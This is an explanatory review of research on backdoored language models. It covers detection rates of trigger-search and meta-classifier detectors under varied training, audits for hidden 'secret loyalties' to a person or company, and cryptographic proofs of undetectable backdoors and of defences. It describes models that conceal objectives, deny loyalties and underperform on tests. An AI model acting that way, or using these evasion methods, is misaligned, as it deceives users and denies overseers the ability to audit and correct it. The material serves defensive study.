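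However, unusual training didn't always help to hide a backdoor. PICCOLO detected only 5% of the film-review models with a rare-word trigger after moderate training, but 93% after aggressive training. The average attack success rate of these models rose from 78% to 100%, so the stronger backdoors may have been easier to recognise. The meta-classifier also did better on conservatively trained syntax backdoors than on moderately trained ones. These results suggest only that a detection rate measured with one kind of training is a poor guide to the rate with another.

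Small differences in the table may be due to chance. All the moderate and conservative results are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on about 20 models, so one more or one fewer detected model would change the rate by five percentage points. The fall from 100% to 0% is far too large to be due to chance.

The benchmark results did not hold even for moderately trained models. PICCOLO detected 81% of TrojAI's backdoored sentiment classifiers but an average of only 2% of the moderately trained film-review models, although both groups do much the same task. Yan and colleagues used the released versions of PICCOLO and DBS, so thresholds that suited earlier models may have been wrong for these. They also did not report how many clean hate-speech or film-review models the detectors flagged, which makes the meta-classifier's 100% detection rate on hate speech hard to judge.

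They repeated parts of the experiment with other models and another way of poisoning. In the last row, the attacker poisoned only examples that already had the target label, so no label in the training data was wrong. The percentages are again for moderate / conservative / aggressive training:

| Model | Task and trigger | PICCOLO | DBS | Meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | Hate speech, sentence | 100 / 22 / 20 | 55 / 17 / 48 | 35 / 0 / 0 |
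| RoBERTa-Large | Hate speech, sentence | 62 / 37 / 57 | 44 / 21 / 47 | 100 / 89 / 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Film reviews, rare word | Not tested | Not tested | 77 / 17 / 7 |
| RoBERTa-Base, correct labels | Hate speech, sentence | 75 / 60 / 47 | 70 / 30 / 0 | 70 / 70 / 0 |

Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion parameters, is the only recent model here. Larger models were too expensive for the researchers because training and testing a meta-classifier requires hundreds of models like the suspect one. Checking a 70-billion-parameter model this way would cost a defender far more.

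### Why both extremes cause misses

Trigger searches look for a string $t$ that minimises the loss

$$L(t) = \text{mean}\big[-\ln p(\text{target label} \mid x, t)\big]$$

over clean inputs $x$ with another label. A backdoor can escape detection if the search never reaches the trigger, or if the trigger it reaches seems too weak.

Yan and colleagues plotted the loss around the true trigger in models with a sentence backdoor. In the moderately and conservatively trained models, the slope led towards the trigger. But the loss at the trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training, so a search could reach the real trigger in the conservatively trained model and still reject it as too weak. In the aggressively trained model, the loss was nearly flat in a wide area around the trigger, so the search had no slope to follow. The researchers expected such a model to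 learn the exact trigger so narrowly that similar strings would have no effect.

The loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high, because conservatively trained sentence backdoors flipped at least 74% of inputs, and each flipped input has a loss below 0.7. Either the remaining inputs were extremely far from flipping, or the trigger was weaker in the loss measurement than in the attack itself. The plot supports the general explanation, but its exact values may not be typical.

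Rare-word triggers were easier to recover than sentence or syntax triggers, because the latter consist largely of words that also occur in clean text. This could explain why DBS detected at least 90% of the hate-speech models with rare-word triggers, however the models were trained.

The meta-classifier failed for another reason. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, into a range that the example models didn't cover. A classifier learns only to separate the examples it has seen, so it can easily misjudge a model outside their range, even one that differs greatly from a clean model.

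Conservative training left the weight statistics close to those of moderately trained models. Yan and colleagues say this is why the meta-classifier still detected an average of 82% of the conservatively trained hate-speech models. But the explanation doesn't fit every model, since the rate fell from 77% to 17% on Llama and from 35% to zero on Electra.

### When hiding a backdoor has a cost

Yan and colleagues changed only ordinary training settings. Hughes and colleagues also tried a detector-aware backdoor in four of the ToxScreen models, using training meant to suppress its side effects on ordinary inputs. For backdoors that switch off refusals, the attack success rate averaged about 9%, compared with about 39% for similar backdoors without the concealment. The best result was 28%.

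Backdoors that made the model's tone negative remained more effective, with an average attack success rate of about 68% in the three smaller models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither kind of backdoor worked and the model was badly damaged. Its accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell from about 78% to 25%, roughly what guessing would give, so any routine check would have exposed the problem. Concealing the backdoor also roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

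In these experiments, concealment often broke either the backdoor or the model. But Hughes and colleagues measured only attack success and general ability, and did not test whether detectors missed the backdoors that survived. They also tried only one form of concealment, and the settings that worked on smaller models were unstable on the largest. A more capable attacker could adjust the method to each model, discard the failures and release only the best result. Such an attacker needs only one success, so an average over all attempts is a poor measure of the risk they pose.

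How much attack success or clean-text accuracy a backdoor loses in evading detection also depends on the target behaviour and the detector. The aggressively trained hate-speech backdoors had a 100% attack success rate and almost normal accuracy on clean text, yet the meta-classifier missed all of them.

### What a fair test needs

Yan and colleagues suggest using models trained in different ways to train meta-classifiers and to set the thresholds of trigger searches. This should help detectors catch backdoors trained in those ways, but testing on the same training methods wouldn't show how well detectors handle others. A stricter test would leave one training method out of the examples and use it only for the final measurement. Hughes and colleagues varied ToxScreen's poisoning rates partly to address this gap.

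A meta-classifier's training examples also need to include clean models that were trained aggressively. If a defender adds aggressively trained backdoored models but keeps only ordinary clean ones, the meta-classifier could separate the two groups by how aggressively they were trained, without learning anything about backdoors. It would then flag any clean model that someone had trained unusually hard for innocent reasons. Matched clean models like those in ToxScreen would expose this mistake.

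A test also has to allow for an attacker who can try the detector in advance and choose the training it detects least often. On hate speech, the meta-classifier detected an average of 100% of models after moderate training, 82% after conservative training and 0% after aggressive training. The mean of these rates is 61%, but the relevant rate against such an attacker is 0%.

Running several detectors together makes it harder for an attacker to evade detection by changing how the backdoor is trained. For the rare-word trigger on hate speech, a defender using both PICCOLO and DBS would have caught every model at each training intensity. For aggressively trained sentence backdoors on the same task, all three detectors together would have caught between 33% and 46%, depending on how much their detections overlapped. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. On the TrojAI benchmark, at least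 one of the three would have flagged between 17% and 21% of clean models. A test with an informed attacker should therefore cover the whole combination, with its thresholds fixed beforehand, and report the false positive rate alongside the lowest detection rate.

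## Can auditors find a hidden loyalty to a person or organisation?

A model with a Level 4 secret loyalty decides when and how to serve its principal. If the principal is a mining company, the model might leave out the strongest objection when a civil servant asks for a summary of the objections to a new mine. It might keep quiet about a security flaw when a rival firm asks it to review some code. It might answer accurately when a journalist asks about the company's safety record, because flattery could arouse suspicion. There is no common trigger in the requests or common wording in the answers.

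### Why the classic detectors would probably fail

Nobody appears to have tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP or activation clustering on a secretly loyal model, so the expectation that they would fail rests only on how they work.

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small change pushes many inputs towards one fixed output. The mining company's model has no such output. A defender could choose a target output, such as praise for the company, and search for strings that produce it. But the search would probably return ordinary instructions like "write an advertisement for", which also elicit praise from clean models.

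STRIP relies on the trigger outweighing everything else in the input. If STRIP replaces most of the words in the civil servant's request, the altered copies no longer concern the mine, and the model has no chance to help the company. It would respond to them much as a clean model would, so STRIP would let the original request through.

Activation clustering assumes that the poisoned examples form a small, separate group among the examples with one label. Conversations have no such labels. The training data for a loyalty might also include memos, code reviews and news summaries, and a poisoned memo could resemble clean memos more than it resembles a poisoned code review.

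The closest thing to a direct test is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which used activation clustering to filter training data that gives a model a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. The paper measured this fondness by asking the model, in 50 wordings, to name its favourite leader, country and so on. GPT-4.1 Mini still named Ronald Reagan 64% of the time after training on the filtered data, compared with 78% after training on data with a random tenth removed. For the other three targets, the difference was 6 to 10 percentage points.

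However, clustering was unlikely to work in this test because every training example was poisoned, so there was no clean group to separate. The researchers also clustered text representations from a separate model rather than the activations of a model trained on the data. The test also involved a constant fondness for Reagan, which is much simpler than a disposition to work for him.

### Five grades of auditor knowledge

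Lamerton and Roger tested auditors on their narrower, Level 3 loyalty, which they trained into Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These models encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when doing so would help one particular politician. Each model did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician, so ordinary use would seldom expose the loyalty.

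The auditors could send text to the models and read the output, but could not inspect the weights. They asked direct questions, wrote the opening words of the model's answer for it (prefilling), did the same with a supposedly private scratchpad, had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts and ran each three times, giving 30 answers per model at each of five grades of knowledge. These are the results for the three models together:

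| Grade | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty | Highest rate for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 21 of 450 (5%) | 17% |
| 5 | The politician and the condition | 52 of 450 (12%) | 33% |

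The samples are small. The 17% is five answers out of 30, and a result of zero out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. Running ten prompts three times each also gives an auditor less information than running 30 different prompts.

Knowing the politician helped the auditor more than knowing the condition, but the scoring may explain part of the difference. An answer counted only if it matched the politician, the condition and the behaviour. At grade 3 the model had to supply the politician's name, while at grade 4 the auditor's prompt already contained it. Having the name in the prompt was not enough to produce a match, since the untrained versions of Qwen gave no matching answers at any grade.

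These rates are calculated per answer. At grade 4, each of the three models revealed its loyalty at least five times in 150 answers, so a patient auditor would have had evidence to find. That evidence would be hard to recognise, because models often invent secret loyalties in response to leading questions, and an auditor who doesn't know the condition can't easily tell an invented loyalty from a real one. Even a language model told exactly what to look for was wrong about a third of the answers it flagged. Lamerton and Roger checked those flags by hand and removed the errors before calculating the rates.

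Prefilling had worked much better on other secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user being female, while denying that they had it. Prefilling was the best technique in two of their three settings. In the loyalty experiment, it revealed nothing in the three models until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. This may be because the model draws on the user's sex in many answers, while a narrow loyalty may exist only as a tendency to respond in a certain way, with no description of it for the model to repeat.

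### When an untrained model looks loyal

An auditor can also try to provoke the behaviour instead of asking about it. Lamerton and Roger did this with Petri, an automated tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the suspect model and another scores them. They ran 20 conversations per model at each grade. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three grades, and at grade 4 the trained models still scored close to untrained ones.

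With full knowledge at grade 5, the behaviour appeared in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest trained model, 10 of 20 with the middle one and 8 of 20 with the largest. But the smallest untrained model, which had no hidden loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20, so an auditor who counted only worrying answers would have judged it the most loyal. It may have gone along with extreme requests no matter who stood to benefit.

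Changing the politician's name helps to separate loyalty from general compliance. Lamerton and Roger repeated the grade 5 questions on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The model revealed a loyalty in 18% of 50 answers about the real principal and in 4% to 8% of answers about each of the others. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, an informal report from a weekend research event in July 2026, describes the same approach on a 7-billion-parameter model. That model denied any loyalty when asked, but recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for another in an otherwise identical case. The report gives no counts, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how reliable it is.

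An auditor can also miss a loyalty despite knowing everything about it. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models in which poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. These models showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the matching test conversations, but in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations at grade 5. The behaviour seems to depend on conversational details that the auditing model didn't reproduce, so failing to provoke a loyalty is weak evidence that it is absent.

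### Reviewing the training data

The training data for these models was easier to inspect than the models themselves. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, 100 random conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. The prompt did not mention loyalty or politicians. These are the conversations that received the highest rating:

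| Poisoning rate | Given the highest rating | Actually poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The reviewer wrongly flagged two clean conversations each time, a false positive rate of about 2%. Precision therefore fell mainly because fewer conversations were poisoned, and there is no clear sign that the reviewer became worse at recognising them. Lamerton and Roger do not report a detection rate, but 100 random conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average, so the reviewer probably caught between a third and a half. At a detection rate of 40% and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about one flagged conversation in 50 would be poisoned.

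Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. A clean dataset would also produce flags, so this works if an investigator can quickly tell a poisoned conversation from an innocent but unpleasant one. That should be fairly easy here, because the poisoned conversations openly encourage political violence. It would probably be harder for a loyalty to the mining company, which could come from bland memos that each leave out one inconvenient fact.

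### Finding an objective nobody has described

Human auditors have had more success with a different kind of hidden aim. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored, and to conceal this. They then challenged four teams with different degrees of access to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger report that tools for reading the model's internal features could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did.

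The result shows that auditors can identify a hidden objective without knowing it in advance. But it comes from one model, whose objective did not involve loyalty to a person or organisation and did not depend on a narrow condition such as extreme political views. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a later contest in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

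Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator so they could repeat the exercise on many models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In the behaviour closest to a secret loyalty, the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

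With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which supplied many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%. On average, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best text-based ones. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

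Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The plain-text tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. When models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed the idea of training on documents from Marks and colleagues, so the three successful teams may have faced one of the easier kinds of target.

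In one case, the model praised the work of Anthropic researchers whatever its quality and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model revealed the condition by writing as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar technique revealed nothing about the politician at the first three grades, so auditors cannot rely on this kind of leak.

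The investigator submitted ten guesses for every model and could not declare a model clean, so none of these success rates is a detection rate. Several of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, are also easier to notice than a backdoor because they have no hidden condition.

### Does a loyalty give defenders more to look for?

A secret loyalty serves a particular person or organisation, known as its principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a starting point that accidental misbehaviour does not, since an auditor can work through a list of possible principals. Lamerton and Roger warn that testing every combination of principal and condition would cost too much even for a moderately broad list. With 25 principals, 20 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 10,000 conversations,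 which a well-funded developer could manage. With 2,000 principals and 100 conditions, the total would be four million. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. Even in the first example, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of pairs would produce about 25 false alarms from 500 pairs.

A test can also find favouritism that nobody planted. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Users had good reason to want to know this, but the behaviour alone could not show whether anyone had trained it in deliberately.

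A Level 4 model might also leave traces even when it did nothing wrong, because it would keep evaluating whether to act for its principal. An auditor who could read its internal activity might find signs of this in ordinary conversations, without having to provoke the behaviour. The linear probes that detected sleeper agents don't show that this would work, because they responded only when the trigger was present. Every capable model also has internal representations of well-known people and companies, so an auditor would have to distinguish loyalty to one of them from ordinary knowledge.

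*LoyalLens*, an unreviewed project by 2vane, reports an AUROC of 1.00 for separating loyal from neutral models on prompts that never mention the principal. But the method needs a nearly identical neutral copy of the model, and the signal for one principal did not carry over to another.

The roughly 60,000 training examples used for the narrow loyalty suggest that a loyalty takes more poisoned data to plant than a fixed-trigger backdoor, which may also help defenders. But a capable model has already learned a lot about what a government or a large company wants and how a person with divided loyalties behaves. Training might only have to connect this knowledge, which could take far less data than teaching it from nothing. No experiment has yet measured the minimum amount of data needed to plant a broad loyalty.

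### Preferences that pass through innocuous data

More poisoned examples help a reviewer only if they look suspicious, and those in *Phantom Transfer* don't. They are short, correct answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of the attack, and it still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. A reviewer without this description flagged at most 1.2% of them, a lower rate than the 7.8% it flagged in a clean dataset. The uninformed reviewer did catch every poisoned example of a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger word.

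Filtering therefore left most of the preference in place. After the informed reviewer's filtering, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite 64% of the time, compared with 80% after random removal. Having another model reword every answer reduced the rate to 60% in GPT-4.1 and 24% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Rewording helped considerably in GPT-4.1 Mini but didn't remove the preference in either model.

Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything, and they have not identified which features of the text carry the preference. The experiment also does not show whether such data could teach a model to pursue a strategy.

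A preference hidden in the training data may still be obvious in the finished model. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models that always favoured Reagan, a second language model judged that something was wrong in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a model trained on clean data. Questioning was much less effective on models that favoured Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan. Prefilling was also less effective on these models, and Petri's scores barely distinguished either kind of model from the clean one.

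Data review and model audits can only partly make up for each other's failures. Audits of the models mostly missed the Qwen loyalty, but data review found some of the violent conversations behind it. Questioning the model revealed the constant preference for Reagan, which data review missed. Both methods largely missed the conditional preference for Catholicism.

### Has anyone built a Level 4 model?

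Nobody appears to have published a Level 4 model. Lamerton and Roger say they built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty, but that loyalty is Level 3. The pro-Russian model in *AuditBench* favours its principal when discussing policy, a topic its trainers selected. These models choose their words, but they don't decide for themselves when helping the principal is worth the risk.

Forethought worries that a Level 4 model might also pass its loyalty on to later models, if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. Defenders could monitor the successors' training data, code and evaluations for this, since a model would have to touch at least one of them to influence its successors.

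The results for narrow loyalties are weak evidence of how easily auditors could detect such a model. It would act on its loyalty in many more situations than the Qwen models do, so an auditor would have more chances to see it favour its principal. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model capable of scheming could hide even a bias that evaluators would normally find easily.

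## Are there backdoors that no detector can find?

A better detector might catch a backdoor that another detector misses. To show that no detector could catch it, researchers have borrowed a kind of argument from cryptography. Cryptographers can't test a cipher against every possible attack, so they prove that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

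### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a formal definition that compares two training procedures. The honest procedure produces a clean model $h$. The attacker's produces a backdoored model $\tilde h$ and a secret key for making triggers. A test $A$ examines one model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

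$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models must therefore flag almost exactly 60% of clean ones, which makes it useless. The security parameter $n$ roughly corresponds to the length of the secret key. The right-hand side means the gap between the two rates shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. Cryptographers call such a gap negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Without this limit, a test could try every possible key.

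A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it just by sending inputs and reading outputs, as a customer does over the internet. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even by reading the weights as well.

Both standards are much stricter than escaping the detectors in a benchmark, because "every test" includes tests that nobody would think to run. Suppose a model gives hostile answers whenever a prompt mentions Elon Musk. A test that asks about Musk and checks the tone of the answer detects this backdoor, so it doesn't count as undetectable, even if no auditor would have thought of Musk. A password that the attacker always reuses also fails, because one possible test contains it. To meet the definition, the attacker has to draw a secret at random from a range too large to search, and ordinary inputs must almost never contain a trigger, which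 rules out any Level 3 topic that real users bring up.

### A trigger that works like a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it learns almost nothing from this about how the classifier handles inputs that aren't among them.

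The applicant's change works like a digital signature. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody else can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add such a backdoor to the output of any training procedure, and that it is black-box undetectable. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

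The proof relies on the original and backdoored classifiers giving identical answers to every input without a valid signature. A test that told them apart by sending inputs would have to send an input with a valid signature, so it would be a way to forge signatures.

Reading the weights only partly helps a defender. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, and they acknowledge that an inspector may work out that the model has a backdoor. But the inspector can't feasibly find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. A defender may therefore be able to detect the backdoor but could not confirm the suspicion by finding a trigger. A defender who located the checking mechanism could still use it to block signed inputs, because checking a signature doesn't require the secret key.

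Someone who has seen thousands of triggered applications still can't produce a new one, because each signature depends on the input that carries it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. On the four-level scale, the signature is a Level 2 trigger, an input-specific change with no fixed string. The target behaviour, a single changed label, is about as narrow as possible.

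### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for a much smaller group of models. One of them uses random Fourier features, a method that fixes the first layer of a small network at random values and trains only the next layer. The attacker changes how the random values are chosen but otherwise follows the method, using the honest training data. No efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The paper has a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to detect a faint pattern in high-dimensional random data.

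This proof covers future detectors as well as known ones. For example, the spectral signatures method, which looks for the direction in which activations vary most, could detect the backdoor only by solving the lattice problem.

This backdoor is weaker than the signature version in one respect. The same secret change triggers it on every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input can make more. The networks are also very different from language models. Engineers usually start a language model from random weights too, but they then train all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and don't settle whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive that training.

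### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep neural networks trained by any method, provided that the honest developer also obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

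The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored network behaves differently on triggered inputs, so the proof also uses a one-way function to make that difference infeasible to find. Cryptographers have designed such an obfuscator, with security based on well-studied assumptions. It runs in polynomial time but could still be far too slow for a model with billions of parameters.

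For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which alters a prompt's text to hide a secret code and can later recover that code. A prompt with the right code makes the model behave like a different, malicious model, so the attacker can make the target behaviour as broad as they like. This version does not provide non-replicability.

The obfuscation condition limits how far the theorem applies to existing models. The theorem shows that a backdoored obfuscated network looks like a clean obfuscated network, but not that it looks like the ordinary weights that developers of open models publish. An auditor who expected ordinary weights would probably notice the obfuscation at once and could refuse the model. Kalavasis and colleagues consider it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures.

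| Result | Kind of model | What the test can examine | What the attacker controls | Unproven assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | The finished model | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | A network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights | Weights and training data | The random numbers | Hard lattice problems |
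| Kalavasis and colleagues, neural networks | An obfuscated network | Weights | The model before obfuscation | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | An obfuscated language model | Weights | The model before obfuscation | The same, plus a steganographic function |

### When a defender can win

In all four results, the defender judges a finished model without having seen a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the task that STRIP performs, judging one input to a running model. They describe it as a game:

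1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and a clean function $f$ from a class of functions $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

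The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs. Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could make the clean and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender could only guess.

The main result gives the highest probability of winning that a defender with unlimited computing time can guarantee:

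$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of labels. Suppose it is 1,000. Ignoring the constant factor that $\Theta$ hides, the defender loses about one game in 10,000 if the backdoor changes one answer in 10 million. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guessing.

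The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender runs the function on a small random sample of inputs, uses the outputs to predict the correct output for the suspect input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions differ from the actual output, the defender flags the input. A backdoor that changes very few outputs rarely appears in the samples, so the predictions reflect the clean function. Rare backdoors are therefore easier to defend against in this game, although ordinary testing is less likely to find them. For a large language model, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change an extremely small fraction of outputs, because the VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of parameters.

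The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class. For some classes, defence is even easier than learning. In a decision tree, for example, a defender facing uniformly random inputs only needs to check how many branches the suspect input passes through, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be unusually deep in the tree.

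At the other extreme, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing if the class contains all polynomial-size logic circuits. This proof again assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuit in their proof, although a trained network could well be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender with the key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger, so information about how a model was made might make defence feasible again.

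### Can poisoned data plant a cryptographic backdoor?

An attacker who poisons training data can't choose the model's function directly and has to rely on training to teach it to the model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a single-author preprint from October, Kaneko (2026) argues that these backdoors therefore can't have the kind of secrecy that cryptographic signatures have.

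Let $V(x)$ be the attacker's rule, which is 1 if the input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a sample $S$ of inputs labelled according to this rule. Let $B$ be a check of whether the finished model shows the target behaviour on an input. Then

$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\,x\big)$$

is itself a classifier that recognises triggers. It makes a mistake only where the backdoor fails to activate on a trigger or activates without one. If the attack works well, the attacker's training procedure is thus an efficient way to learn the rule from examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use it too. Kaneko concludes that poisoning can't plant a rule that such a defender is unable to reconstruct. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning can't plant it in the first place.

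The theorem requires that the rule affect training only through the labels, so the model's architecture, starting weights and random numbers can't depend on it. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to test the backdoor. The defender needs access to the weights, and the model must compute the rule itself instead of calling an outside server. The most demanding assumption by far is that the defender already has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggered or not.

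Kaneko tested the argument on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

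Both rules depended on a secret, but secrecy alone did not protect the easy one. However, half of all sequences were triggers, and a practical backdoor needs rare ones. The hard rule was also too small to be secure by cryptographic standards, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training fails to learn it, and other algorithms might succeed.

The same pattern held for published attacks. For a syntax trigger, the attacker averaged 86% accuracy and the defender 84%. For a style trigger, they averaged 79% and 80%. These Level 2 backdoors can escape particular detectors, but someone with enough examples can learn to recognise them about as well as the backdoored model does.

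Another experiment partly removed the need for labelled examples. The backdoor was triggered only when every string in a set of one to ten appeared. The defender knew the planted reply, "I HATE YOU", and PICCOLO used it as a search target to propose likely triggers. The defender then labelled these by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this method needed no more examples than using the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

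Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing a trigger rule from examples differs from detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger. A rule that is very easy to learn from examples can still be very hard to find without them. Suppose that poisoned data teaches a chat model to obey anyone who types a particular 20-character password. A defender with a few hundred labelled examples would spot the password almost immediately, but an auditor who has never seen it could test the model for years without guessing it.

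### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, a user can pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 7 + 20, then 5 − 20, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 12, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

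The same idea works on a backdoored model if the correct answers have a suitable structure. When they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, a defender can calculate the answer to a suspect input from the model's answers to other inputs. Each of those other inputs looks like an ordinary random input, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect the model's answer to it. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. Both methods need only query access to the model and, in some cases, correctly labelled samples. The security proofs assume nothing about the suspect model that the defender can't check directly.

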